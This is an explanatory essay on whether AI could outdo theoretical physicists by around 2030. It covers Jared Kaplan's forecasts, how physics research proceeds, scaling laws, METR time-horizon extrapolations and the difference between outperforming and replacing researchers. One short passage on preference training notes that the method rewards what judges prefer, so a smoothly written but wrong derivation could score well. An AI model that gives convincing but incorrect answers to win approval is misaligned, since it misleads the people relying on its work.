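# Could AI outperform human researchers at theoretical physics by around 2030?

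## The prediction and the work it is about

Theoretical physicists construct mathematical theories of nature and work out their consequences, rather than do experiments. Since 2024, physicists and AI researchers have argued over whether artificial intelligence could do this work better than people by around 2030. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has shaped much of the argument with two forecasts, one in 2024 and a bolder one in 2026.

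### Kaplan's two forecasts

On 5 June 2024 Kaplan spoke online for thirty minutes to the Strings conference at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In the one-sentence abstract of *Human Level AI by 2030?* (2024), he said he would explain why AI could plausibly become "better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade". CERN (2024) billed Strings as the flagship annual conference for string theorists, theoretical physicists who describe elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings in the hope of fitting gravity and quantum mechanics into one theory. About 400 of them attended in person and several hundred more followed online, according to CERN Courier's *An intricate web of interconnected strings* (2024).

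Kaplan also trained as a theoretical physicist. His doctoral adviser at Harvard was Nima Arkani-Hamed, one of the best-known living theorists (INSPIRE, *Jared D. Kaplan*). According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, he spent fifteen years as an academic physicist, held a post at Johns Hopkins University, and then helped build GPT-3 and Codex at the AI company OpenAI. He is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which sells AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the matter. In November 2026, *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (周, 2026), a Chinese report on physicists who moved into AI, put the company's valuation at up to about $1.4 trillion just before a planned stock-market listing.

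Most of the 2024 talk concerned AI in general. Kaplan argued on his slides that AI improves predictably as developers add data, computing power and larger models, and that he saw "no compelling blockers at all" on the way to human level. He also listed doubts, and wrote that it was "definitely possible" he was "just crazy". General AI systems were then weakest at reasoning and mathematics, and he expected the real difficulty in long tasks to be recognising and fixing mistakes. The objection he found most compelling was that if AI was about five years from automating knowledge work, its share of the economy should already have been much larger.

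Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of string theory, looked through the slides and found little in them about AI doing theoretical physics. In *Strings 2024*, Woit (2024) doubted that AI could do really creative work in the subject, but thought it would probably soon be better than the conference's speakers at the kind of thing they were talking about. His judgement is at least as much about string theory as about AI, but it shows that someone who doubts AI's creativity could accept something close to Kaplan's claim for much ordinary research.

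Kaplan went further in an interview with Natalie Wolchover, a columnist at *Quanta Magazine*, for *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (Wolchover, 2026), published on 26 January. Wolchover was asking what future particle physics had now that CERN's collider had found no particles beyond the known ones. Kaplan replied that ten-year plans hardly mattered, because in ten years AI would be building the colliders. He gave about a 50% chance that "theoretical physicists will mostly be replaced with AI" within two or three years. By then, he said, AI would be writing papers as good as those of Arkani-Hamed or Edward Witten "pretty autonomously". As Arkani-Hamed's student, Kaplan had helped to open new lines of work on scattering amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists compute how likely particles are to interact in a given way.

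The forecasts differ in confidence, date and content. Kaplan called an outcome plausible in 2024 without giving a probability, then gave a probability of 50% in his 2026 forecast. Two or three years from January 2026 is early 2028 or early 2029, about one to three years before "the end of the decade", which could mean the end of 2029 or of 2030.

The change in content is harder to rank as stronger or weaker. Papers "as good as" Witten's are a lower bar than research better than any human's, if that is what the abstract meant by "better than humans". But replacing theorists would take more than good papers, because it also depends on whom universities hire and what funders pay for, as the former amplitudes physicist Matt von Hippel objected in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (4gravitons). If theorists still fill their departments in 2029, the outcome forecast in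 2026 will not have happened, but the 2024 claim could still come true.

Wolchover also asked Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral theorist at CERN, who did not believe the prediction. Cesarotti pointed to the mistakes chatbots make and to students who rely on them too heavily. "AI is making people worse at physics," she said. She was speaking of the chatbots and students she had encountered by early 2026, so her complaint is relevant to Kaplan's forecast only if chatbots keep making such mistakes.

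### What theorists do

Kaplan did not break research into its parts in either forecast, and some parts suit a machine much better than others. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which physicists survey the literature and find a problem, form a hypothesis and build a model, derive its consequences on paper or by simulation, interpret the results, repeat the cycle if necessary, and write up the work. Separating the choice of question from the rest gives seven stages: noticing something unexplained, choosing a question, building or picking a theory, turning the question into a calculation, calculating, checking, and comparing the result with experiment. Albert Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight went through all seven.

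Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, conflicted with Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. Special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly across any distance. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and that it turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than they could explain with Newton's theory (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

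Einstein could have drawn many questions from this. In 1911 he chose a narrow one, which was how far a ray of light bends when it grazes the edge of the Sun. He had reason to think that gravity affects light, because someone in a closed, accelerating box would see a light ray curve, and he held that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish acceleration from gravity. Astronomers could also test the answer with a telescope, by photographing stars that appear right beside the Sun during a total eclipse. Physicists use the word "taste" for this kind of early judgement about which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, before the work is done.

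Next Einstein needed a theory. In 1911 he had only the argument about the box, from which he had also worked out that clocks run slower where gravity is stronger. By November 1915 he had general relativity, in which mass curves both space and time.

To calculate something from a theory, a physicist has to decide what to leave out. When calculating how the Sun bends light, they treat the Sun as a perfect sphere that does not rotate, treat light as a thin ray, ignore the gas around the Sun, and assume that the ray bends so little that its path is almost straight. Lu and colleagues regard such justified approximations as central to theoretical physics, and as one of the things that set it apart from formal mathematics, where the work starts from axioms and ends in a proof.

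The calculation that follows is short. Suppose first that light falls like any other body, as in Newton's theory. A ray that passes the Sun's centre at distance b feels a sideways acceleration of about GM/b², where G is Newton's constant and M the Sun's mass, and feels it for a time of about 2b/c, where c is the speed of light. It therefore picks up a sideways speed of 2GM/(bc). Dividing by its forward speed c gives the angle:

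angle = 2GM/(c²b)

For a ray at the Sun's edge, this comes to about 0.87 arcseconds. Einstein's 1911 argument led to the same formula. In general relativity, the curvature of space adds an equal amount of bending, which doubles the angle to 4GM/(c²b), or 1.75 arcseconds. That is about the apparent width of a two-centimetre coin seen from more than two kilometres away.

The next step is to check the formula. It correctly gives no bending if the Sun has no mass, and less bending for rays that pass further out. The units cancel, as they should for an angle, which is a pure number, because GM/c² (about 1.5 kilometres for the Sun) and b are both lengths. The assumption of a nearly straight path also holds up, because 1.5 kilometres is tiny beside the Sun's radius of roughly 700,000 kilometres. But the 1911 and 1915 formulas both pass all these tests, which can expose mistakes in a calculation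 but not a wrong or incomplete theory.

A German expedition planned to measure how far the Sun bends starlight by photographing the eclipse of August 1914 from Crimea, but the outbreak of war stopped it. Had it succeeded, the astronomers would have compared their plates with Einstein's earlier prediction, which matched the Newtonian value and was half the one he reached a year later. Two British expeditions photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919, one from Sobral in Brazil and one from the island of Príncipe off West Africa. The best Sobral plates gave about 1.98 arcseconds and the Príncipe plates about 1.61, both closer to general relativity's prediction than to the Newtonian value. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but its images were blurred and the astronomers gave them little weight. Radio measurements have since confirmed general relativity's prediction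 to better than a tenth of one percent.

Many theorists never reach this last stage. CERN Courier notes that string theory has so far lacked concrete experimental predictions. Much of Kaplan's audience in 2024 therefore worked almost entirely in the earlier stages.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

The systems Kaplan had in mind grew out of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. Developers use an enormous body of text to adjust these numbers so that, given the words so far, the network assigns a high probability to the word that comes next. In his slides, Kaplan describes this as "just curve fitting", applied to text instead of data points. To predict the next line of a physics derivation well, the network has to capture something about how derivations work, though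 how much it captures has to be tested by experiment.

Predicting text does not make a useful assistant, so developers train the network further. In the method on Kaplan's slides, people or another AI system compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second network to score any answer. In his example, the question asked for the third president of the United States. "Thomas Jefferson" scored 391, and a hesitant guess at Elon Musk scored −26. Developers then adjust the LLM by trial and error on many questions so that it gives answers that score well. This procedure rewards what the judges prefer, which is a risky substitute for correctness in physics because a wrong derivation can read very smoothly.

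A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. In 2024 Kaplan said that reasoning had been roughly his biggest doubt about AI, but that it now looked tractable by simple means such as "scratch pads", where the model writes out its working. Developers often train these models on problems with known answers and reward working that leads to the right answer. An ordinary LLM given the starlight problem might produce the famous 1.75 from memory. A reasoning model would be more likely to write out the sideways pull, how long it acts and the resulting angle, and might recheck a factor of two that looked wrong.

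An agent is an LLM plus software, called a harness, that lets it act on a computer. The LLM writes a command, for instance to run a program that traces a light ray past the Sun in small steps. The harness runs the program and adds the output to the LLM's input, and the LLM then writes its next command. This loop can run for hours, and the agent saves notes in files so that earlier results stay available. In *Some HEP-TH News*, Woit describes how people at Anthropic gave their model Claude a one-sentence statement of a very long scattering-amplitude calculation. They then told it that they were going to sleep and that it should keep working, with an update every four to six hours.

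### Why theory looks like an early candidate

Theoretical physicists work with text, equations and code, all of which an AI agent can read and write. Every stage of the starlight prediction except the comparison with experiment could in principle be done on a computer. A chemist's agent, by contrast, eventually needs a person or a robot to do lab work.

Kaplan's rule of thumb, given on his slides, was that AI would first automate low-stakes work with a lot of available data, such as art and programming. He guessed that nursing might come last. Theoretical physics is low-stakes, since a wrong derivation injures nobody and an agent can discard it and try again. An agent can also make many attempts at once, because the hardware that trains a large model could, by Kaplan's estimate, run at least millions of copies of it.

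The second condition holds better for some stages than for others. Physicists have posted their papers openly for more than thirty years, so AI systems can learn from vast numbers of finished calculations. But the papers rarely record which approaches were abandoned, or why the physicists chose one question over others. A model trained on them therefore gets far more examples of calculating than of choosing. Kaplan conceded that AI systems learn perhaps a thousand times less efficiently than people, but dismissed this as irrelevant to their impact. His dismissal is easier to accept for calculation than for the choice of questions, where examples are scarce.

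Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at a Max Planck institute for quantum optics, warn of a related weakness in calculations, where an LLM may apply a standard approximation formula without checking that its conditions hold. They argue that physics will need models with specialised training and tools for checking physical consistency. Such tools would catch a violation of energy conservation or a mismatch of units, but they would not have caught the error in Einstein's 1911 result, because the fault was in the theory he started from.

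## What it would mean to outperform human physicists

Kaplan's phrase "better than humans" does not specify which humans AI has to beat, how much time and money each side may spend, or who decides the winner. These details matter because an AI that solves the problems it is given faster than any professor may still be unable to find a problem worth solving. Four readings cover most of what people in the debate mean.

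### Four readings of the claim

On the calculation reading, outperforming human physicists means beating experts at solving well-posed physics problems. A problem is well-posed if its statement fixes what counts as the right answer. An example is "By what angle does general relativity bend a ray of light that grazes the Sun?"

On the project reading, outperforming human physicists means that AI can take an assigned research question to a correct, publishable paper without expert help, and do it better than experts can. For example, the AI might be asked whether gravity bends light enough for astronomers to notice. It would have to choose a theory, decide what to leave out, think of a test such as observing stars during a solar eclipse, and catch its own mistakes.

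If outperforming physicists means doing better research, AI would choose its own questions and produce physics that experts judge better than the work of leading theorists. It would have to notice something like the conflict between special relativity and Newton's gravity, and see that it was worth years of work.

On the no-human-contribution reading, AI outperforms human physicists when adding even a physicist as good as Einstein to an AI project would no longer improve the result.

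Kaplan named no opponent, budget or judge for any of these. Reasonable choices would be:

| Reading | AI's opponent | Time and money | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A specialist in the subfield the problem comes from | A few days, at no more than the specialist's pay | An answer that experts worked out and checked beforehand |
| Project | An experienced researcher in the subfield, with a group of ordinary size | Several months, at the cost of that group | Independent specialists who check the paper |
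| Research | The few leading theorists | Several years, at the cost of a well-funded group | Physicists across the field, with some years' hindsight |
| No human contribution | The same AI working with the best physicist available | The same total for both sides | The judge for the task in question |

On the calculation reading, comparing AI with a median researcher would set the bar too low, because most physicists are out of practice outside their own subfield. The whole field would be too high a bar for the research reading. Even Witten would fail that test, since thousands of theorists together produce more good physics than he does.

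With no limit on money, a company could run a million copies of a mediocre system and publish the one success. Von Hippel set such a limit when he challenged AI companies to solve a big problem in scattering amplitudes with the computing resources an academic can get. He had named the long calculation that Anthropic's staff left Claude to work on while they slept, and Claude finished it for one to two thousand dollars, as Woit reports on the blog page *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory*. That is far less than a theory group costs for a month. Even a well-funded group has at most a faculty adviser, a postdoc and several graduate students, according to *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by particle theorists in the United States.

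Under every reading except the calculation one, people must judge whether AI has outperformed physicists, because physics rarely offers a firmer test. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, points out that most results in theoretical physics rest on arguments that the community trusts without a rigorous proof. Fleming and colleagues doubt that any single score can capture the range of skills a theorist needs, and would rather pool the opinions of many theorists who have used a model. For the research reading, von Hippel's description of Witten's papers is a usable standard. Physicists look forward to them, find the ideas inspiring and the writing clear, and very rarely find a mistake.

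All four readings compare AI with human physicists, so AI could outperform every theorist and still leave the great problems unsolved. Kevin Goldstein, a high-energy theorist in Johannesburg, expects the world's best theoretical physicists to be "silicon-based" within five years, but he thinks a unified theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely in the near future because experiments cannot easily reach the energies involved. His remarks come from *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, so the wording may not be exactly his.

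The readings also can't be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. An AI might do brilliant work on questions it chose to suit its strengths, yet fail on many that someone else assigned. However, if adding the best theorist to an AI's research effort brings no improvement, the AI must be at least roughly as good as that theorist, because the team could have ignored the AI and used the theorist's own work.

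### Grades of autonomy

Fleming and colleagues sort AI agents by how much they do on their own. A supervised research assistant does nontrivial work closely with people, who guide it and verify its results. An autonomous scientific assistant applies established methods to complex but predictable tasks that need little new insight, such as running simulations or using existing data to rule out versions of a new particle theory. An autonomous scientist, or a swarm of them, works on nontrivial research problems and, in the extreme case, generates and explores its own hypotheses.

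A supervised assistant can satisfy the calculation reading, because it may outcalculate every specialist even if a person still sets up each problem and decides what to do with the answer. The autonomous assistant can carry out long stretches of a project, but it doesn't satisfy the project reading when the question needs a new idea. Only an autonomous scientist could satisfy the project reading in full, and only the extreme version could satisfy the research reading. No grade corresponds to the no-human-contribution reading, because an agent that needs no supervision might still do better with a physicist's help.

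The grades describe how independently an agent works, which doesn't show that it works well. Fleming and colleagues treat the viability of autonomous scientists as an open question. They suggest formal theory as the natural place to test it, because its data follow from definitions and researchers can generate and check them without an experiment.

Other scales end at a lower level of autonomy. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, a researcher still provides an idea or a well-posed question and outlines a plan, even at the highest level. The researcher then steers the work, verifies the results and decides which are worth publishing. An agent at that level would not yet satisfy the project reading.

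### A thousand minor papers

Suppose an AI writes a thousand sound papers a year, none of which changes how anyone thinks about physics. If human groups would have done worse on the same questions with the same money, the AI satisfies the project reading. It still falls short on the research reading, because no number of small corrections to Newton's theory would add up to general relativity.

A large number of such papers could make the field harder to follow. In a comment on Woit's post *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), Kevin Zhou, who follows particle phenomenology, wrote that he was seeing far fewer interesting papers and more very incremental ones, and that his local journal club was having trouble finding new papers worth discussing.

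Publication is also too weak a test of whether work is "sound". *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025) discusses a *Physics Letters B* paper that, in the blogger's view, was published mainly to show what an AI could do. The paper was about whether certain changes to quantum field theory could be compatible with special relativity, but Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had shown by 1990 that closely related changes to quantum mechanics would allow faster-than-light signals. The journal's referees let the paper through, so independent specialists are better judges for the project reading.

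Woit thinks that much of fundamental theory already consists of minor papers, or worse. In *Some Notes on AI* he says the subject has been stuck for a long time, with a lot of research going into "ever-more irrelevant calculations", and concludes that AI agents will probably soon do this kind of work better than people. He has seen the field this way for years. In *The End of (one type of) Physics* he wrote that the science writer John Horgan made a good case in 1996 that high-energy theory was running out of major progress. But Woit thinks AI is unlikely to replace the best theorists within two or three years.

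Arkani-Hamed, however, has promoted amplitude calculations in the hope that they will inspire a new, geometrical definition of the underlying theory. If he is right, an AI that produces them faster has done only part of the job, because someone still has to find that definition. If Woit is right, an AI that overtakes the typical theorist has met a low standard, and its success would show more about how predictable the work had become than about whether AI can discover anything. Either success would support the calculation reading and perhaps the project reading, but it would leave the research reading open.

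Woit's standard is also easy to shift, since a critic can call any work unproductive once AI does it well. Physicists could prevent this by rating the importance of a set of open questions before anyone knows which ones AI will answer.

### A correct theory that nobody understands

In October 2026 OpenAI came close to supplying an example when it announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use for every known force except gravity, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the result consisted of a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language and about a million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right problem,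 but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the long proof. Woit argues that the result establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem specifically excludes.

A machine-checked proof can fail to improve experts' understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen makes this complaint about another AI proof, in quantum computing, whose interesting idea he had to dig out of a section deep in the paper. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the mathematician William Thurston's view that formal arguments alone are not enough for a discipline, which depends on people creating and communicating understanding. OpenAI has in effect made explanation a separate job. The company claims no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and the people who explain them receive credit for their write-ups, according to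 Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

Unlike pure mathematics, physics can test its claims by experiment. If an unreadable computer program had predicted in 1911 that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, the eclipse plates of 1919 would have favoured it over Einstein's own 1911 figure. Astronomers could have used the program without understanding it. But they would not have known whether to trust it near a black hole, where light can bend sharply, and they would not have learned that mass curves space. Fleming and colleagues discuss a similar program that physicists could build now, a large neural network trained on experimental data. Its parameters would contain some theory of the data, and they hope researchers could extract that theory in a form people can understand.

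Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, told an American Physical Society meeting in March 2026 that humans may be no more capable of understanding a theory of everything than cats are of understanding chess (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*).

A theory of that kind could satisfy the research reading where experiments can test it, because experts could reasonably judge it better than any human theory if it made better predictions. In quantum gravity, experts have almost no data, and a formal proof would show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not that the assumptions describe nature. They would then have to rely on understanding the argument. Kaplan's 2026 forecast also requires clarity, because he spoke of papers as good as Witten's, which physicists value partly for being clear.

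AI could also produce work that people understand but do not care about. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers the possibility of a separate "AI mathematics" that is already known or uninteresting to humans. Similar work in physics would not count as outperforming physicists under the research reading, because human experts are the judges.

### The physicist with agents, and the case of chess

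If a physicist working with agents does better than either could alone, the no-human-contribution reading is false. The research reading may still be true, because the agents alone might beat every unaided theorist. Schwartz described this kind of collaboration in his most optimistic prediction at the March meeting, when he said that physicists who used AI could give the world "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one".

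Chess went through such a period. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, it no longer made sense after 2005 to compare the best human with a chess program. Yet in 2005 Arno Nickel, a leading correspondence chess player, used an ordinary PC and shop-bought software to beat Hydra, arguably the strongest chess supercomputer of the time, 2.5 to 0.5. An account copied into the forum thread *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?* claims that the software alone would have lost every game to Hydra.

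In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and may use any program they like. Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th world championship under these conditions with 10 points out of 16, and ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament* comments that handling the programs well is not enough to succeed. Jon Edwards won the 32nd. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) advises that when a program rates several moves almost equally, players should study grandmaster games with the same structure and follow a human plan rather than arbitrarily accept the program's first choice. He also remarked on how hard it had become to win a game. In the next final, which began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws.

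Chess programs could beat every human by around 2005. Human help seems to have stopped improving their play about fifteen years later or more, if it has stopped. The evidence for the later date is weaker. Championship games set one human with a program against another, so a win could come from better hardware as well as from a better human. Draws are also ambiguous, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and near that level neither a good human nor a better program can show an advantage.

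Physics has no such limit and no fixed rules, so good physicists might keep contributing for longer than good chess players did. That period could also be shorter if AI learns to do what the physicists contribute. At the March meeting, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that asking questions was the essence of good physics and so far entirely human. But Chua reports that Ginsberg and Schwartz both predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

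It also matters who works with the AI. Zhou observed that good physicists get good papers out of AI by giving it good problems and frequent feedback, while people without training get nonsense because their prompts are nonsense. An amateur's help may therefore stop improving an AI's work long before the help of a physicist like Witten does.

### Outperforming is not replacing

Von Hippel objects to Kaplan's talk of replacement with a thought experiment. On his blog, 4gravitons, he imagines an AI that reliably writes papers physicists like as much as Witten's, and for the same reasons, and asks who would lose their job.

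Witten would not lose his job to AI, since he is retired. Von Hippel thinks universities would not start dismissing physicists either, because they hire people whose work current researchers find promising and who can win grants, rather than hiring to get the most research for their money. An AI cannot apply for a grant. Physicists might hand most of their work over to AI themselves, but some subfields would do so early and others would forbid it. Rich enthusiasts might also pay for AI physicists until human physicists had nothing left to do. Von Hippel has done writing work for one donor whose foundation is trying to build an AI physicist. He expects donors to concentrate on topics they have heard of, which would again make progress uneven.

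Von Hippel suspects that training under Arkani-Hamed misled Kaplan into believing that universities hire whoever does the best research. In practice, physicists often disagree about which research is best. Von Hippel also thinks that physicists could be replaced too early, because people who already want to cut funding can cite AI as a reason now, without waiting for it to write papers like Witten's.

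The argument is convincing on its main point, that ability alone does not determine the date. It is less convincing as a reason to expect slow change for everyone, because it mostly concerns established researchers. Students and postdocs hold temporary posts, often funded by grants, and a supervisor can leave a post empty without dismissing anyone. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whose view Woit summarises in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, expects AI to upset the system in which senior researchers rely on students and postdocs to produce many mediocre papers. Von Hippel treats money for staff and money for equipment as separate, but Fleming and colleagues want grants to pay for heavy use of AI agents. Unless the grants grow, this spending will leave less for salaries.

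However, in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, Sarah Demers says physicists agree most widely that whoever signs a paper is responsible for its contents and needs a way to validate them. Demers chairs Yale's physics department and is leading work on an American Physical Society policy statement on AI, due around spring 2027. As long as journals and funders hold signers to this standard, they will need physicists to sign, even for work that AI did better than any physicist could.

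Theorists could keep their jobs and still lose the work they trained for. In a later post on 4gravitons, von Hippel, who has since written for Anthropic's science blog, describes "quieter, more personal AI apocalypses", in which people feel their own world is ending and must work out how to go on. He thought many mathematicians were already considering that possibility.

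## The argument from the trend in AI capabilities

The usual argument for Kaplan's forecast starts outside physics. It extends the recent improvement of AI in general to 2030 and asks what such systems could do for a theorist. It has four premises:

1. AI systems have become more capable in a predictable way as developers used more computing power, data and training.
2. The rise will continue until about 2030.
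3. It carries over to research in theoretical physics.
4. The level AI reaches by then exceeds that of the best human physicists.

If only the fourth premise fails, AI will do competent physics research by 2030 without outperforming the leading theorists.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan helped to make the measurements behind the first premise. In 2020 he and nine colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published formulas that relate how well an LLM predicts text to the resources used to train it. The formula for computing power is

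L = (C₀/C)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. L is the "loss", the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the word that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The formula assumes that developers choose the network's size and the amount of text sensibly for the computation available.

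Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. Later versions of the formula add a constant, because no network can predict text perfectly.

In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), a talk at a school for start-up founders, Kaplan called these trends as precise as anything in physics or astronomy. Because they had held over many orders of magnitude, he expected them to hold for a long time. He also described a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows text prediction. Andy Jones, a researcher working alone with perhaps a single graphics processor, had trained networks to play the board game Hex. Their strength, measured on the scale used for chess ratings, rose along straight lines as he used more computation.

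A lower loss does not by itself make a network better at research. The loss is an average over all words, and most words in a physics paper are easy to predict. If a network derives the bending of starlight but leaves out general relativity's factor of 2, it gets only a few symbols wrong among hundreds, so its loss on that page hardly changes even though its answer is half the true value. Networks also learn to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true. A network trained on all the physics written up to 1911 would have lowered its loss by learning Einstein's incorrect 1911 figure for the bending of starlight.

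Reinforcement learning partly avoids this second problem, because developers can reward a correct answer that nobody has written down. It has also driven much of the recent progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reports that the year's gains came largely without larger training runs and were most striking where answers are easy to verify. The first premise is therefore well supported as a claim about test results, but the 2020 formula explains only part of the improvement.

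### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability in a unit closer to research. It collects tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and has AI agents attempt them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve can be written as

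p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which p = 1/2.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's first chart showed it doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth then sped up, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, put it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

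Suppose a theory project takes 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon as "at least 16 hours". Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. That would take 28 months (until mid-2028) if the horizon doubles every four months, or 49 months (until spring 2030) if it doubles every seven.

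Those dates are for a 50% chance of success, and a physicist would want better odds. METR's 80% horizon for the same model was 3.1 hours, so reaching 2,000 hours takes about 9.3 doublings and the dates move to spring 2029 or summer 2031. (The technology writer Ramez Naam gives the 80% horizon as four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would thus bring both dates forward by less than three months.)

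On 20 November 2026, METR published newer measurements that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they agree with the earlier trend.

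| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, March 2026, 50% success | at least 16 hours | 7.0 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026, 80% success | 3.1 hours | 9.3 | spring 2029 | summer 2031 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, 50% success | about 40 hours | 5.6 | summer 2028 | end of 2029 |

These calculations are based on software-type tasks and are at the edge of what METR can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 collection took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In a March analysis, METR (2026) noted that no task was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, which can be larger for the strongest models. Lee gives METR's range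 for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

A factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time. The pace of doubling matters far more, and nobody has measured it for tasks that take a year.

Cautious extrapolations have so far been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she already thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). If the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is right, its horizon is at the top of her range, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

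### Schwartz's graduate-school scale

Matthew Schwartz has made the same kind of extrapolation for physics. In an essay on Anthropic's website about a calculation he had supervised, he ranks LLMs by the stages of a Harvard doctorate. First-year students mostly take courses, and he thinks LLMs reached that level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any course the department offers. Second-year students work on well-defined projects whose methods are known, and he puts Claude Opus 4.5 at that level in December 2025. He expects LLMs to reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc by March 2027, based on "blunt extrapolation".

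The arithmetic is consistent, since one year of graduate school every four months would add nearly four years between December 2025 and March 2027, taking a second-year student to about the end of a doctorate. But the rate comes from only two data points, which also fit a curve that flattens at the level of a second-year student. The first point is based on coursework and the second on a single project under an expert's supervision, and Schwartz judged both himself.

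The stages also require different abilities. Schwartz writes that students from the third year on choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong. He says LLMs are creative but lack taste. His two data points measure progress only up to the stage where taste starts to matter, so they are weak evidence about how fast LLMs will get past that stage.

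In a talk in March 2026, Schwartz also predicted that LLMs would surpass human intelligence within five years. Chua reports that he used the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, as a stand-in for intelligence, and said it was growing about tenfold a year. Publicly described models do not appear to have grown that fast. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so tenfold growth each year would have meant 175 quadrillion by 2026, far more than any published model has. His essay predicts that AI will outperform people in every domain somewhat later, in "the deep future (~10 years)". The two forecasts may refer to different things, but it is unclear whether he expects AI to overtake physicists closer to 2031 or 2036.

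### Money, power and pauses

The second premise could fail because further progress becomes too expensive. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Developers at first used only a small part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total, the amount can grow only as fast as the total does. Based on the November figure of 3.6 months, the slowdown seems not to have begun by autumn 2026, but it could still begin in 2027.

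Electricity is another limit. With the same chips and training time, ten times the computation needs ten times the power. If a company trains a model in a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, a tenfold increase in computation would need the output of about ten reactors. Better chips and training methods reduce that number. The kind of gains Bengio and colleagues describe also avoid part of the problem, because they did not depend on larger training runs.

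Running the models costs money too. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI released in November. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest tenth used about $23,000 a day. At the October rate, the median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, enough to pay several postdocs.

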